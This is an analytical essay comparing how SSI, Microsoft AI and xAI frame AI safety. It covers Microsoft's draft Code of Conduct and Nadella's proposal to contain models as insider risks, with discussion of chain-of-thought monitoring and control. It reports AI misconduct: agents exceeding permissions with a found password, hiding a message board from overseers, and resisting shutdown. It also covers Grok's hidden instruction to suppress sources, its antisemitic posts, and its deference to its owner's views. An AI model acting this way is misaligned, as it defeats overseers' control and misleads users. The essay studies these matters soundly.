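By November 2025 Sutskever was no longer sure about the plan in the founding statement. When Patel asked whether SSI still intended to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He saw merit in avoiding daily competition but gave two reasons to change course. The practical reason was that superintelligence might take a long time, and he estimated that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away. The other was that powerful AI does some good by being out where people can see it.

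He argued that essays about AI can't prepare people for it, just as a conversation about old age can't make a young person feel frail. In his view, most people who work on AI can't imagine future systems either, and the only remedy is "showing the thing". He said he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, and that this might affect SSI's plans. OpenAI has long defended its own releases on similar grounds.

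He also denied that a straight shot would have meant a sudden release. Any plan would be gradual, he said, and the only question was what to release first. But in 2024 he had told Bloomberg that SSI's first product would be the safe superintelligence and that the company would "not do anything else up until then", as GZERO Media reported.

Sutskever's description of the product had also become more specific. He spoke of a "superintelligent 15-year-old", eager but ignorant, who would go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor, rather than a finished mind that could already do every job. Nuclear safety is a poor model for such a system, because engineers can test a reactor design before anyone switches it on, but no lab can fully test a system whose most important abilities will develop after its release. SSI would need ways to monitor and correct the system while it learned, and Sutskever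 did not describe any.

It is also unclear whom SSI wants its system to be safe for. Sutskever told Patel that companies should aim for AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life", partly because he expects the AI itself to be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so a system with that goal might not keep people in charge. Sutskever accepted that it was possibly not the best criterion, but said it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to draw on.

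Patel asked twice what set SSI apart from other labs that wanted superintelligence to go well. Sutskever pointed to its technical approach and predicted that the labs' strategies would converge as AI grew more powerful. If he is right, every lab will share the goal in SSI's name, and SSI's distinctive feature is its secret research method.

### Nvidia's computers and the missing model

On 27 July 2026 SSI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a partnership. NVIDIA (2026) said that its investment and access to its newest Vera Rubin systems would let SSI increase its computing power "by an order of magnitude". *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI said the increase would take 12 months and wrote on X that "our research is worth scaling". In the press release SSI still said it had "one goal and one product".

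The announcement's only claim about safety is that SSI is pursuing a "powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence". It also says that Nvidia invested after "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. Nvidia's engineers may well have seen something impressive, but Nvidia also sells the chips, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggests that SSI will probably return the investment by buying them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, praised Sutskever's past breakthroughs and looked forward to new ones, but did not mention safety. Nvidia's review is a poor substitute for an independent inspection because Nvidia is both a supplier to SSI and an investor in it. A lab should be able to show that its safety is "ahead" before it takes a step like a tenfold increase in computing power.

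A month later, much of the industry thought SSI was about to release its first model. Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, had said on a podcast in early August that a launch was planned for that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had also invested in SSI, wrote that he had just gained access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. According to 机器之心, he did not name the model, but others connected it to SSI within hours. Globes reported, without naming a source, that some of the investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product.

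The rumours concerned continual learning. An ordinary model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers, stop changing when its training ends. It can use a document during a conversation, but it forgets the contents afterwards. SSI's model would supposedly update its weights as it read. Globes reported that earlier attempts at this had made models lose knowledge or safety restraints. It cited estimates that SSI had solved the problem, but also wrote that it was "not at all certain" the company had built a safer model. Any lab that releases such a system will face a new difficulty, because the model can change after its safety tests.

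According to FutureSearch, SSI shipped nothing in its first 28 months. FutureSearch put the chance of any public release or announcement before 2027 at 8%, down from 38% in August. It sees the Nvidia deal as the start of a long scale-up, not as preparation for a launch. If SSI does release something before 2029, FutureSearch considers a research paper or public demonstration (29%) slightly more likely than a limited product (24%).

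SSI never announced the rumoured model, so it has made no claims about that model's safety. It has not published test results or said what it would do if a test went badly. This is consistent with a plan to release nothing until the work is finished. It also leaves the public with no way to know whether SSI's models have already misbehaved in private, as OpenAI's and Google's have.

### Researchers and patient investors

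SSI's founding statement is largely a job advertisement. It ends by inviting "the world's best engineers and researchers" to join and do their "life's work". It describes SSI as an American company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, and says these are good places to recruit. The promise of no "product cycles" appeals most to researchers, many of whom dislike building product features and have watched launches take priority over their work. Constellation Research's analyst predicted that most of the business software industry would ignore SSI, but that it would be "a dream" for AI enthusiasts. SSI is still small. Globes reports that it has more than 50 employees, and 智东西 found 33 people on LinkedIn who listed it as their employer.

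The other audience is investors who can wait a decade or more. The venture firm Sequoia Capital describes the company only with SSI's slogan about one goal and one product. For these investors, "safe" probably matters less than "superintelligence" and Sutskever's record, which includes the image-recognition system AlexNet and OpenAI's GPT models. The promise to sell nothing would put off most shareholders, so it filters out those who want quick returns. The promise is less useful for judging whether SSI is careful. Giving up early revenue would deter a lab that wants money soon, but a reckless lab that wanted only to reach superintelligence first could do the same.

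SSI's safety message doesn't address consumers or business customers because the company has nothing for them to buy. The phrase "safe like nuclear safety" wouldn't help them judge whether an assistant will invent a bank balance. The message also leaves out governments, because most of what officials do about AI starts from a product on the market, a contract or a public accident, and SSI has given them none of these. In its founding statement, SSI asks nothing of governments, including shared rules or an inspectorate.

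Sutskever's change of mind makes this harder to defend. SSI has shown its research to Nvidia, but Sutskever told Patel that companies needed to show powerful AI to governments and the public, who would want to act once its power was visible.

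## "Humanist superintelligence" at Microsoft AI

In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would serve only people. The same month, Sutskever told Patel that AI should care about all sentient life. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Microsoft hired him in 2024 to run its consumer AI products.

### A superintelligence with limits

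In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) described extremely capable AI that always works in the service of people, in contrast to "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". A humanist system would act on its own only within limits, and people could control it. Its developers would aim it at particular problems instead of trying to beat humans at everything. In *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, a recruitment notice he posted the same day, he added that such AI "amplifies human potential, not replaces it".

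Suleyman's term "humanist" is mainly about rank, unlike "safe" and "responsible". According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, he wants an AI that is "subservient to humans" and keeps them "at the top of the food chain". But an obedient system could still help its owner defraud customers. Suleyman's answer is that the AI should serve humanity as a whole, though he did not explain what it should do when its owner's wishes conflict with humanity's interests.

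His best example is medical. The New England Journal of Medicine regularly publishes difficult cases for its readers to diagnose. Suleyman wrote that Microsoft's MAI-DxO system solved 85% of them, while human doctors managed about 20% and ordered more expensive tests. A program that only diagnoses patients could be better than any doctor and still plainly subordinate, because it gives an opinion and a doctor decides. But MAI-DxO, his example of a narrow system, is software that directs general-purpose language models, and it got its best score with one of OpenAI's.

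Another of his examples isn't narrow at all. He promised an "AI companion for everyone" that would help people learn, work and feel supported.

### Free to compete with OpenAI

Until the autumn of 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, in which it was a major investor, barred it from doing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train. Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*). The two companies renegotiated in October, and Suleyman announced his superintelligence team on 6 November. Microsoft kept its early access to OpenAI's best models.

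Goldman and Kahn consider the word "humanist" a deliberate contrast with the more technological goals of OpenAI and Meta. If so, Microsoft is setting itself apart from its rivals, but only mildly, since Suleyman's essay names none of them. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, thinks Suleyman's concern is genuine and notes that he was raising it long before ChatGPT.

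### Control before capability

Suleyman acknowledged that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. He argued that developers would have to contain it, meaning secure and control it, as well as align it. They could never finish this work because the system would keep improving itself. Every other lab, start-up and government would have to succeed too. He wrote that nobody he had met had "a reassuring answer". He therefore proposed more specialised systems, which he thought would be easier to control and would still bring almost all of the benefits.

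He told Albergotti that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission" and that developers would have to give up some capability so that people could stay in control. For example, people need to supervise models in a language they understand, while the models work with columns of numbers. If a model could reason better without words, a lab that required it to reason in words would get a weaker model.

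Suleyman didn't say how much capability he would give up. Promising to stop short of the maximum required little sacrifice in 2025, because Microsoft was behind its rivals. He told Axios that his team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models. Microsoft could also keep selling OpenAI's models to customers who wanted more capable ones.

Whether a superintelligence can stay subordinate depends largely on how general it is. Chess programs have been better than any human for about two decades, and people can easily control them because they only play chess. People might also hold the off switch of a general system, but if they couldn't follow its plans, they could only guess when to use it. Altman and Brockman made a similar point in their November 2026 proposal.

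Suleyman proposes keeping systems specialised and restricting their autonomy. But he also told Axios that Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement, "and we should". The term refers to AI improving itself or helping to build its successors. In his essay, he wrote that containment would never be finished because AI would keep improving itself. He admitted that deciding when to let systems learn on their own was "a difficult one to manage".

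Competition could also weaken the limits. Suleyman acknowledged a "collective action problem", because less safe models might develop faster and operate more freely, and he called for companies and governments to coordinate. He did not say whether Microsoft would keep its limits if they didn't. Microsoft could afford to keep them longer than most labs could, because it earns most of its money from other products. But if it sold customers a rival's less restricted model instead, its own limits would do little to reduce the danger.

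Suleyman also wrote that Microsoft rejects "narratives about a race to AGI". On the same day he told Axios that "we are accelerationists", and he told Goldman and Kahn that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was "totally right" about the need to accelerate. These statements are compatible if he objects to treating victory as the goal but not to speed. But he also had competitive aims: he wanted his team to be the best place in the world to build AI, "bar none", and Microsoft was trying to become less dependent on OpenAI. He told Goldman and Kahn that the industry should go "as fast as possible within the constraints of making sure it doesn't harm us", so the meaning of his promise depended on constraints that his essay did not spell out.

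### The draft Code of Conduct

The company spelled out many of them in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft it published for public comment on 14 September 2026. The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Claims Journal's *Microsoft Joins AI Firms Calling for Caution With Cutting-Edge Models* (2026) summarizes the 15,000-word document as "People matter more than AI".

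Microsoft opens its draft AI code of conduct by predicting that superintelligent systems will surpass people at most tasks within a decade, and calls controlling them "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced", as quoted in MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026). Ten months earlier, Suleyman had hoped to reduce that challenge by building specialised systems, unlike the broadly capable ones Microsoft now predicts.

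The draft Code is mostly about what a model should do when instructions or goals conflict. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*, explains that the Code takes priority over users' preferences and any particular task, and that it includes "absolute limits" on cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and deepfakes. THE Journal, an education-technology magazine, reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that Microsoft also ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task.

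Several duties follow from that ranking. Microsoft's models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must communicate in ways that people can understand, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). They may not hide their reasoning (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026), or use deception or collusion to escape control by authorised people or systems (Сизов). The controller therefore need not be a person, and someone has to decide who is authorised, so most people may have no say even if humans stay in charge.

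The duty to fail a task rather than break a rule is probably the most useful. If a company asks an agent to repair a database, and the agent lacks the necessary permission but finds an administrator's password in an old file, the draft says it should stop and report that it couldn't do the work. Microsoft wants any violation to count as a failure, because a model rewarded in training for finished work, however it was done, will learn to break rules. If every violation lost the reward, training would not encourage rule-breaking. In practice developers can only penalise the violations they detect, and OpenAI missed its agents' message board for months.

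Microsoft also limits how far its models may help with computer security. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Sets Cyberattack Boundaries, Chain of Command* that the company distinguishes defensive research from the capability to carry out attacks. This distinction is hard to apply because researchers often have to show that an attack works to prove that a flaw is serious.

The Code doesn't yet govern anything, including the models Microsoft sells today. Microsoft spent five to six months preparing it and then allowed six weeks for comments, including on how AI should treat someone in a sensitive state. Suleyman told Reuters that Microsoft would use it to train models after the comment period, and Revell reports that it is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond.

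Even the final version will cover only Microsoft's own models and not those the company hosts for others, as Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*. A customer who runs a rival's model on Microsoft's servers has to rely on the rival's rules, some of which are similar. OpenAI promises in its *Model Spec* (2025), a rulebook for model behaviour, that customisation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products will never override the more important rules.

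### Nadella's insider

Training a model on a code doesn't guarantee that it will follow the code. To address this, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026) that companies treat advanced models as insider risks. Security specialists use the term for people whose legitimate access lets them do damage. An insider need not be malicious, he argues, because any capable actor can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control.

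Nadella begins by saying that engineers can trace a fault in an ordinary program to particular lines of code, but nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. Companies are nevertheless giving models sensitive data and letting them act. He writes that a supplier's assurances don't relieve the customer of responsibility, so customers should separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". For example, they might buy a model from one company but decide for themselves what data it may use and what it may do.

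Nadella considers it essential that people can read a model's chain of thought, and he rejects "neuralese", reasoning in a form that people can't read. But he doesn't rely on the chain of thought, because it may not reflect the model's actual reasoning. He thinks models should check one another, but warns that a company can end up with one opaque model monitoring another, which he calls "nested black boxes". The software that enforces permissions therefore has to sit outside the model, where the model can't change it. For example, an accounting agent could draft payments but have no way to send them, however well it reasoned.

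Nadella sets out seven principles. Companies should:

- avoid depending on a single model for important work;
- keep tamper-proof records of what models do;
- test the whole system, including how it fails;
- set permissions independently;
- keep audits independent of the model;
- contain every model from the start, so that an authorised person can always stop it mid-task;
- disclose incidents promptly.

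Several of these measures address failures from earlier in 2026. Better records might have exposed the OpenAI agents' message board, and prompt disclosure would have spared Google the criticism it received for keeping quiet about Gemini's break-ins. Eighteen months earlier, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already proposed treating a model like an employee who might be a saboteur.

The comparison with employees is least convincing for the superintelligence in Nadella's title. A bank can control its staff partly because its auditors are about as clever as the staff and because thieves fear prison. A model that is better than any person at finding security flaws might find one in the controls. Nadella accepts that more advanced models will need more advanced containment, but he explicitly sets alignment aside. A company that had neglected alignment would have no other protection if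 containment failed.

His advice also suits Microsoft's business, which includes selling software for managing identities, permissions and security logs, and hosting other companies' models. He concludes that the most trustworthy system will be "the one that enables us to trust the model the least". Customers who took this seriously would have less reason to care whether Microsoft's own models were humanist.

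### The dispute over model welfare

Suleyman ranks people above machines, which has brought him into conflict with Anthropic over model welfare, the idea that people may have moral duties to AI systems. In an essay in August 2025 he called model welfare "both premature, and frankly dangerous", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft's CEO of artificial intelligence believes advocating for rights, model welfare*. He worried about "seemingly conscious AI", which would combine fluent language, an empathetic personality, memory, a sense of self, claims to have experiences, and its own goals and autonomy. He argued that such a system would exist only if somebody chose to build it, and that developers should not.

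If they build it anyway, Suleyman expects the damage to come from what people believe, whether or not the AI is conscious. eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’* quotes his prediction that it would "exacerbate delusions" and create more problems of dependence. He also expected some people to demand legal protection for AI and others to resist, which would divide society and complicate existing struggles for rights. In late 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026), he added that telling models in training that their welfare matters would make them very hard to control.

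Microsoft put his view into the draft Code, where it calls its AI "not conscious" and rejects "the idea that models might deserve welfare, or be entitled to rights". Antipov (2026) reports in *Microsoft решила, что ИИ не личность. Новые модели обучат подчиняться человеку* that the models are also not allowed to imitate consciousness or demand rights.

Anthropic describes itself as "deeply uncertain" whether Claude could have sentience or moral status, according to Reuters. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" for Claude because the company expects a model trained on human writing to reason with human concepts, and because it thinks some human-like qualities "may be actively desirable". In October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026).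 The ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. To defend such a rule, Anthropic needs to believe only that nobody can rule out that Claude is conscious.

The two companies are partly addressing different questions. Suleyman is concerned with how believing that machines are conscious would affect people, while Anthropic is concerned that people might be harming machines. Both concerns could be justified, but Microsoft's flat statement that its AI is "not conscious" is stronger than Suleyman's argument requires, and scientists have no agreed test that could confirm it.

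His argument about control matters most for safety. A model that has learned that its interests count might have a reason to resist being switched off. But Anthropic instructs Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down, so it evidently doesn't think concern for a model's interests conflicts with human control. Researchers could test the argument by training two models the same way, except that only one is trained on language about its welfare, and comparing what they do when someone tries to stop them.

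Microsoft also has a commercial interest in whether AI has rights, because a company can't freely own, copy and delete something that does. But its products pull it towards the kind of AI that Suleyman wants to avoid. He promised everyone a companion that would adapt to its user's life, offer support and sometimes push back, which requires memory and at least the appearance of empathy.

### Who else wants people in control

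OpenAI has moved closer to Suleyman's language. On the day of his essay, it published its own call for control over superintelligent systems. In September 2026 it wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). In November it mentioned people's control in the title of its proposal for shared limits. Nearly every lab now promises human control, but their plans for keeping it differ.

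| Lab | What is supposed to keep people in control | What remains unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft AI | Subordinate systems with limited autonomy, and controls outside the model | How much capability it will give up |
| OpenAI | A shared limit on how far AI gets ahead of people | Where the limit is and who enforces it |
| Google DeepMind | Training models to have the right goals, and monitoring them in case that fails | Whether this would work on a superintelligence |
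| SSI | Possibly AI that cares about sentient life | Whether people would stay in charge |

Microsoft and OpenAI originally differed over what to build. Suleyman wanted specialised systems with lasting restrictions on their autonomy. OpenAI wants to give everyone a "personal AGI" and to raise its proposed limit as people learn to manage more capable models. The difference has shrunk because Microsoft now sells a general reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, and expects superintelligence to surpass people at most tasks.

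The clearest remaining difference is over the status of AI. Microsoft rules out welfare and rights for its models, while *Microsoft's AI head says AI should be built for people* (Çelebi, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies that were exploring such questions. The term "humanist" now distinguishes Microsoft more clearly from Anthropic than from OpenAI.

### Software buyers, officials and a wary public

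Microsoft's most important audience is the companies that buy its software. Albergotti argues that they aren't asking for superintelligence and would be happy with "average intelligence with superhuman reliability". These customers want control for practical reasons, because an unpredictable model needs a person to check its work, which makes it less useful for important tasks. Nadella made his argument to them in November, when he told a Commonwealth Bank audience in Sydney to surround models "with very capable layers". Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, explains why this argument appeals to a bank, which would never let an analyst sign for the treasury account just for being brilliant.

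Microsoft AI also makes a more ordinary sales pitch to the same customers. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Is Exploiting Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model* treats "humanist superintelligence" as a slogan for the company's AI ambitions. The menu on the Code's web page advertises MAI-Thinking-1 for its "top SWE-Bench Pro results", which measure programming ability.

Suleyman appealed to governments on both sides of the argument about regulation. He told Goldman and Kahn that acceleration was "critical for America", and he wrote in his essay that accountability and oversight were "to be welcomed when the stakes are this high". Few officials would object to either statement. The keenest accelerationists are the most likely to object, and Albergotti quotes the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz's claim that slowing AI down will cost lives. By September 2026 Microsoft was taking a clearer position.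 Сизов reports that it supported Anthropic's call to pace the development of frontier AI, particularly the idea of placing outside evaluators inside labs. After the Hugging Face attack, Suleyman told Reuters that it was "clearly now time to coordinate among the labs".

The essay opens by asking the wider public what kind of AI the world really wants. Albergotti notes that hundreds of prominent people, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had called for a ban on superintelligence a month earlier. The word "humanist" offered some reassurance to people who found "superintelligence" frightening. More concretely, the consultation on the Code let them object before Microsoft trained any models on it. Microsoft could show how much their objections counted by publishing them next to the final version.

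## "Truth-seeking" and "woke" at xAI

Microsoft, OpenAI and Google all promise that people will stay in control of powerful AI. When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he argued instead that an AI that cared enough about the truth would want humanity to survive. Since then, he and his company have used "truth-seeking" mostly to make a political point, attacking other chatbots as "woke".

### Safety through curiosity

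Musk described the idea to the television host Tucker Carlson in April 2023. He wanted to build "TruthGPT", an AI that would try to understand the universe, and he thought this "might be the best path to safety", according to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*. He also told Carlson that training AI to be deceptive was a path to "AI dystopia", as Zahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT.'* He gave the full argument at xAI's launch in July, in an online talk that Readwise has transcribed. It has five steps:

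1. Developers who train an AI to say acceptable things that it does not believe are teaching it to deceive.
2. A powerful AI that has learned to deceive is dangerous. Musk's example was HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the crew to a monolith without telling them about it, and it solves the problem by killing them.
3. Developers can't fix this by programming good morals into the AI, because someone can flip any moral code into its opposite. Musk called this the Waluigi problem, after the villainous double of the video-game character Luigi. Physics has no opposite to flip to.
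4. An AI that wants to understand the universe will keep people alive, because "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity".
5. The safest AI is therefore one that is "maximally curious" and always tries to shrink the gap between what it thinks is true and what is true.

The first two steps are a serious argument. An AI that lies convincingly can defeat every check that depends on its answers, and Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an AI giving convincing answers that it knows are wrong as their example of misalignment. Developers who accept the argument also don't have to decide whose morals an AI should have.

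But the first step assumes that a model has honest beliefs which its training covers up. Musk undercut this in the same talk when he said that a model trained to predict the next word on the internet will give answers that are "popular but wrong", and that in an earlier age it would have said the sun goes round the earth. If he is right, a developer who removes the trained politeness will be left with a model that repeats the average of the internet, which may be no closer to the truth. The step also treats every diplomatic answer as a lie, though a chatbot that declines to give an opinion or lays out two positions hasn't deceived anyone. Musk said that on subjective questions an AI could explain which answer follows from which belief.

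The claim about flipping morals confuses an AI's beliefs with its goals. Nobody can invert the facts about how a virus spreads, but they are equally useful to a doctor and a terrorist. An AI could have perfectly accurate beliefs, report them honestly and still pursue a terrible goal.

The fourth step is the weakest. Musk argued for it by comparing Earth with Mars and the moons of the solar system, which are duller. But a superintelligence would have other options, such as using the planet's materials to build bigger telescopes and computers. Even if it found people interesting, it might not treat them well. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, recalled the short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer kills all but five people and keeps those five alive to torture for its amusement. Biologists find fruit flies fascinating, and they breed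 and kill them in enormous numbers. A curious AI might also learn what it wanted from a few thousand people and have no use for the rest.

Musk's version makes people's survival a side effect of what the AI is interested in studying, whereas Ilya Sutskever's suggestion that AI should care about sentient life at least makes their welfare part of the goal. Musk didn't claim to be certain of his idea. "That's actually the best thing that I can come up with," he said at the time, according to Dezeen.

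At the launch, Musk also supported more ordinary precautions. He wanted a regulator to act as a referee, and said an extra six or 12 months spent making AGI safe would probably be worthwhile. He said Tesla's humanoid robots would need an off switch that no update from the internet could change. A colleague argued that xAI should understand the inner workings of its models, as engineers do with a rocket. These ideas are sounder than the argument from curiosity and resemble what Microsoft and Google now propose, but they never became part of xAI's image.

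### What "woke" adds

The message had a political side from the start. A listener at the launch complained that ChatGPT had begun "editorializing the truth", for example by saying that there are more than two genders, and asked whether this was why Musk had founded the company. Musk replied that AI developers were optimising for political correctness, which he called "incredibly dangerous". He predicted that xAI's answers would offend many people.

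"Woke" first meant alert to racial injustice, and critics now use it for progressive views they see as forced on others. By applying the word to AI, Musk connects a cultural complaint to his fear of human extinction. Most companies say their content safety rules protect users. But if political correctness trains AI to lie, and training AI to lie makes it dangerous, as Musk claims, then the rules themselves are the hazard. When a rival adds a safeguard to reassure the public, Musk can cite it as another example of the danger.

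This counter-positioning is unusually effective, and it has some basis in fact. Several studies have found that popular chatbots lean left. One of them, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek the 62 questions of the Political Compass Test. All six scored left of center, from −1.23 to −0.42 on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). A lean does not prove that anyone at these companies wanted it, since models also pick up views from their training text. Nor does it show that the answers were false, because most of the questions in such tests are about values.

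### The federal order

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which uses the word "woke" only in its title. The order targets "diversity, equity, and inclusion", or DEI. In AI, it defines DEI to include the "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", manipulating how models represent race and sex, and building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

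Trump gave three examples without naming the companies. One model, recognisably Google's Gemini in early 2024, changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third asserted that nobody should "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. These are real faults, and the first is a plain factual error.

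The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means a model is a nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Contracts must include both principles, and a supplier that violates them and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay to shut the system down.

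The principles are harder to apply than they look. DEI is the only dogma the order names, and Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asks what being free of it would mean in practice, since it surely can't mean favouring discrimination. The White House also made a large exception to neutrality by letting developers build in partisan judgments if users ask for them or can easily find out about them. A supplier can show compliance by disclosing its system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a user types anything. A company could therefore give its model a political slant, publish the instructions and have a good case that it had complied.

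The order does not mention xAI, and any company can try to qualify. But it made "truth-seeking", Musk's slogan for two years, a condition for selling to the federal government, one of the world's largest customers. When Trump signed it, he said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

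### Three complaints in one word

People who call a chatbot woke may be complaining about its political slant, its refusals to answer or its rules on harmful content. These faults have different causes and solutions. A slanted chatbot gives a liberal answer to a question on which voters disagree. A chatbot that refuses gives no answer, which may annoy liberals as much as conservatives. A chatbot with strict content rules won't write pornography, insults or instructions for a weapon, for reasons that may have nothing to do with politics.

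A company can fix one of these problems and make another worse. Training a model to avoid politics altogether removes the slant but increases refusals. Relaxing the rules on insults produces more vulgar jokes but may not change the model's opinions on taxes. The label "woke" obscures these trade-offs. It also allows xAI to present a looser attitude to sexual or abusive material as a commitment to truth, although Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes have no obvious connection to the company's stated aim of understanding the universe.

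Which complaint a company is answering also matters for catastrophic safety. Correcting a slant on abortion creates no danger of mass harm, but making a model less willing to refuse requests in general could, because the same training often governs how it responds to requests for insults and for help with weapons.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

A simple test of "truth-seeking" is whether xAI lets Grok give answers that its owner, Elon Musk, dislikes. In February 2025 users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, Musk's social network. In its reasoning they found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without approval. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he stressed the employee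 had come from OpenAI. He also said that Musk had not been involved and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

Whoever wrote it, the instruction for Grok to conceal what it found in its sources was exactly what Musk had warned against. xAI deserves credit for letting users see Grok's reasoning, without which nobody would have caught the instruction so quickly. But blaming OpenAI's culture doesn't explain why one xAI employee could change the answers of a chatbot with millions of users.

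It happened again in May, when Grok began answering questions about baseball and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The company promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and it began publishing Grok's prompts.

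Journalists could therefore read the next change, which xAI made over the 4 July holiday weekend. xAI instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and he announced that Grok had improved significantly. Fortune (2025) reported that a Grok reply to a user described electing more Democrats as "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

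On 8 July Grok posted that people with surnames like Steinberg, which it called "often Jewish", kept turning up in left-wing activism. Asked which historical figure could best deal with "anti-white hate", it recommended Adolf Hitler. It also embraced the name "MechaHitler". xAI took Grok offline for a time and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it. Musk attributed the posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please".

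Users may well have goaded it, as he said, but a chatbot that tells trolls what they want to hear isn't seeking the truth, and the prompt had pushed it toward doing so. The new instructions treated political incorrectness as a sign of accuracy. Some unpopular claims are true, but many others on the internet are unpopular because they are false and hateful, and language models are trained on those too. Alex Mahadevan, a specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people".

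The episode also counts against Musk's argument about flipped morals. He could reply that Grok flipped because it had been trained to have good manners, as the Waluigi problem predicts. But his remedy was a devotion to reality, which xAI had already been promising for two years. In the end, xAI addressed the problem with a filter on hate speech, the kind of content rule it presents as a fault in other labs.

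Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 the next day, calling it "maximally truth-seeking". Developers soon noticed that, when asked for its view on a contested political question, Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts on X and followed them. AiNews reports that Jeremy Howard and Ramez Naam, among others, saw this in new sessions with no mention of Musk. It was unclear whether Grok's instructions or its training caused the behavior. xAI changed the system prompt. The version reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect hidden slants, includes the instruction to "trust your own knowledge and values".

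Even if this behaviour was accidental, it suggests that the model had learned to treat its maker's opinion as the best evidence when asked for the truth on a matter of opinion. Musk's own 2023 suggestion, to explain which answer follows from which belief, would have served users better.

### "The only non-woke AI"

By 2026 xAI was openly comparing its models with rivals'. A spokesperson called the new Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence" and said that every other major model had been "lobotomized by the woke mind virus", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Elon Musk hails Grok 4.20 as the only 'non-woke' AI*. Musk posted screenshots of his comparison of Grok 4.20 with three competitors.

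| Question | Grok 4.20 | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is America on stolen land? | No | Yes | Yes | Complex |
| Is President Trump racist? | No | No yes-or-no answer | No yes-or-no answer | No yes-or-no answer |
| Was Trump right to authorise a strike on Iran? | Yes | No | Too complex | Too complex |

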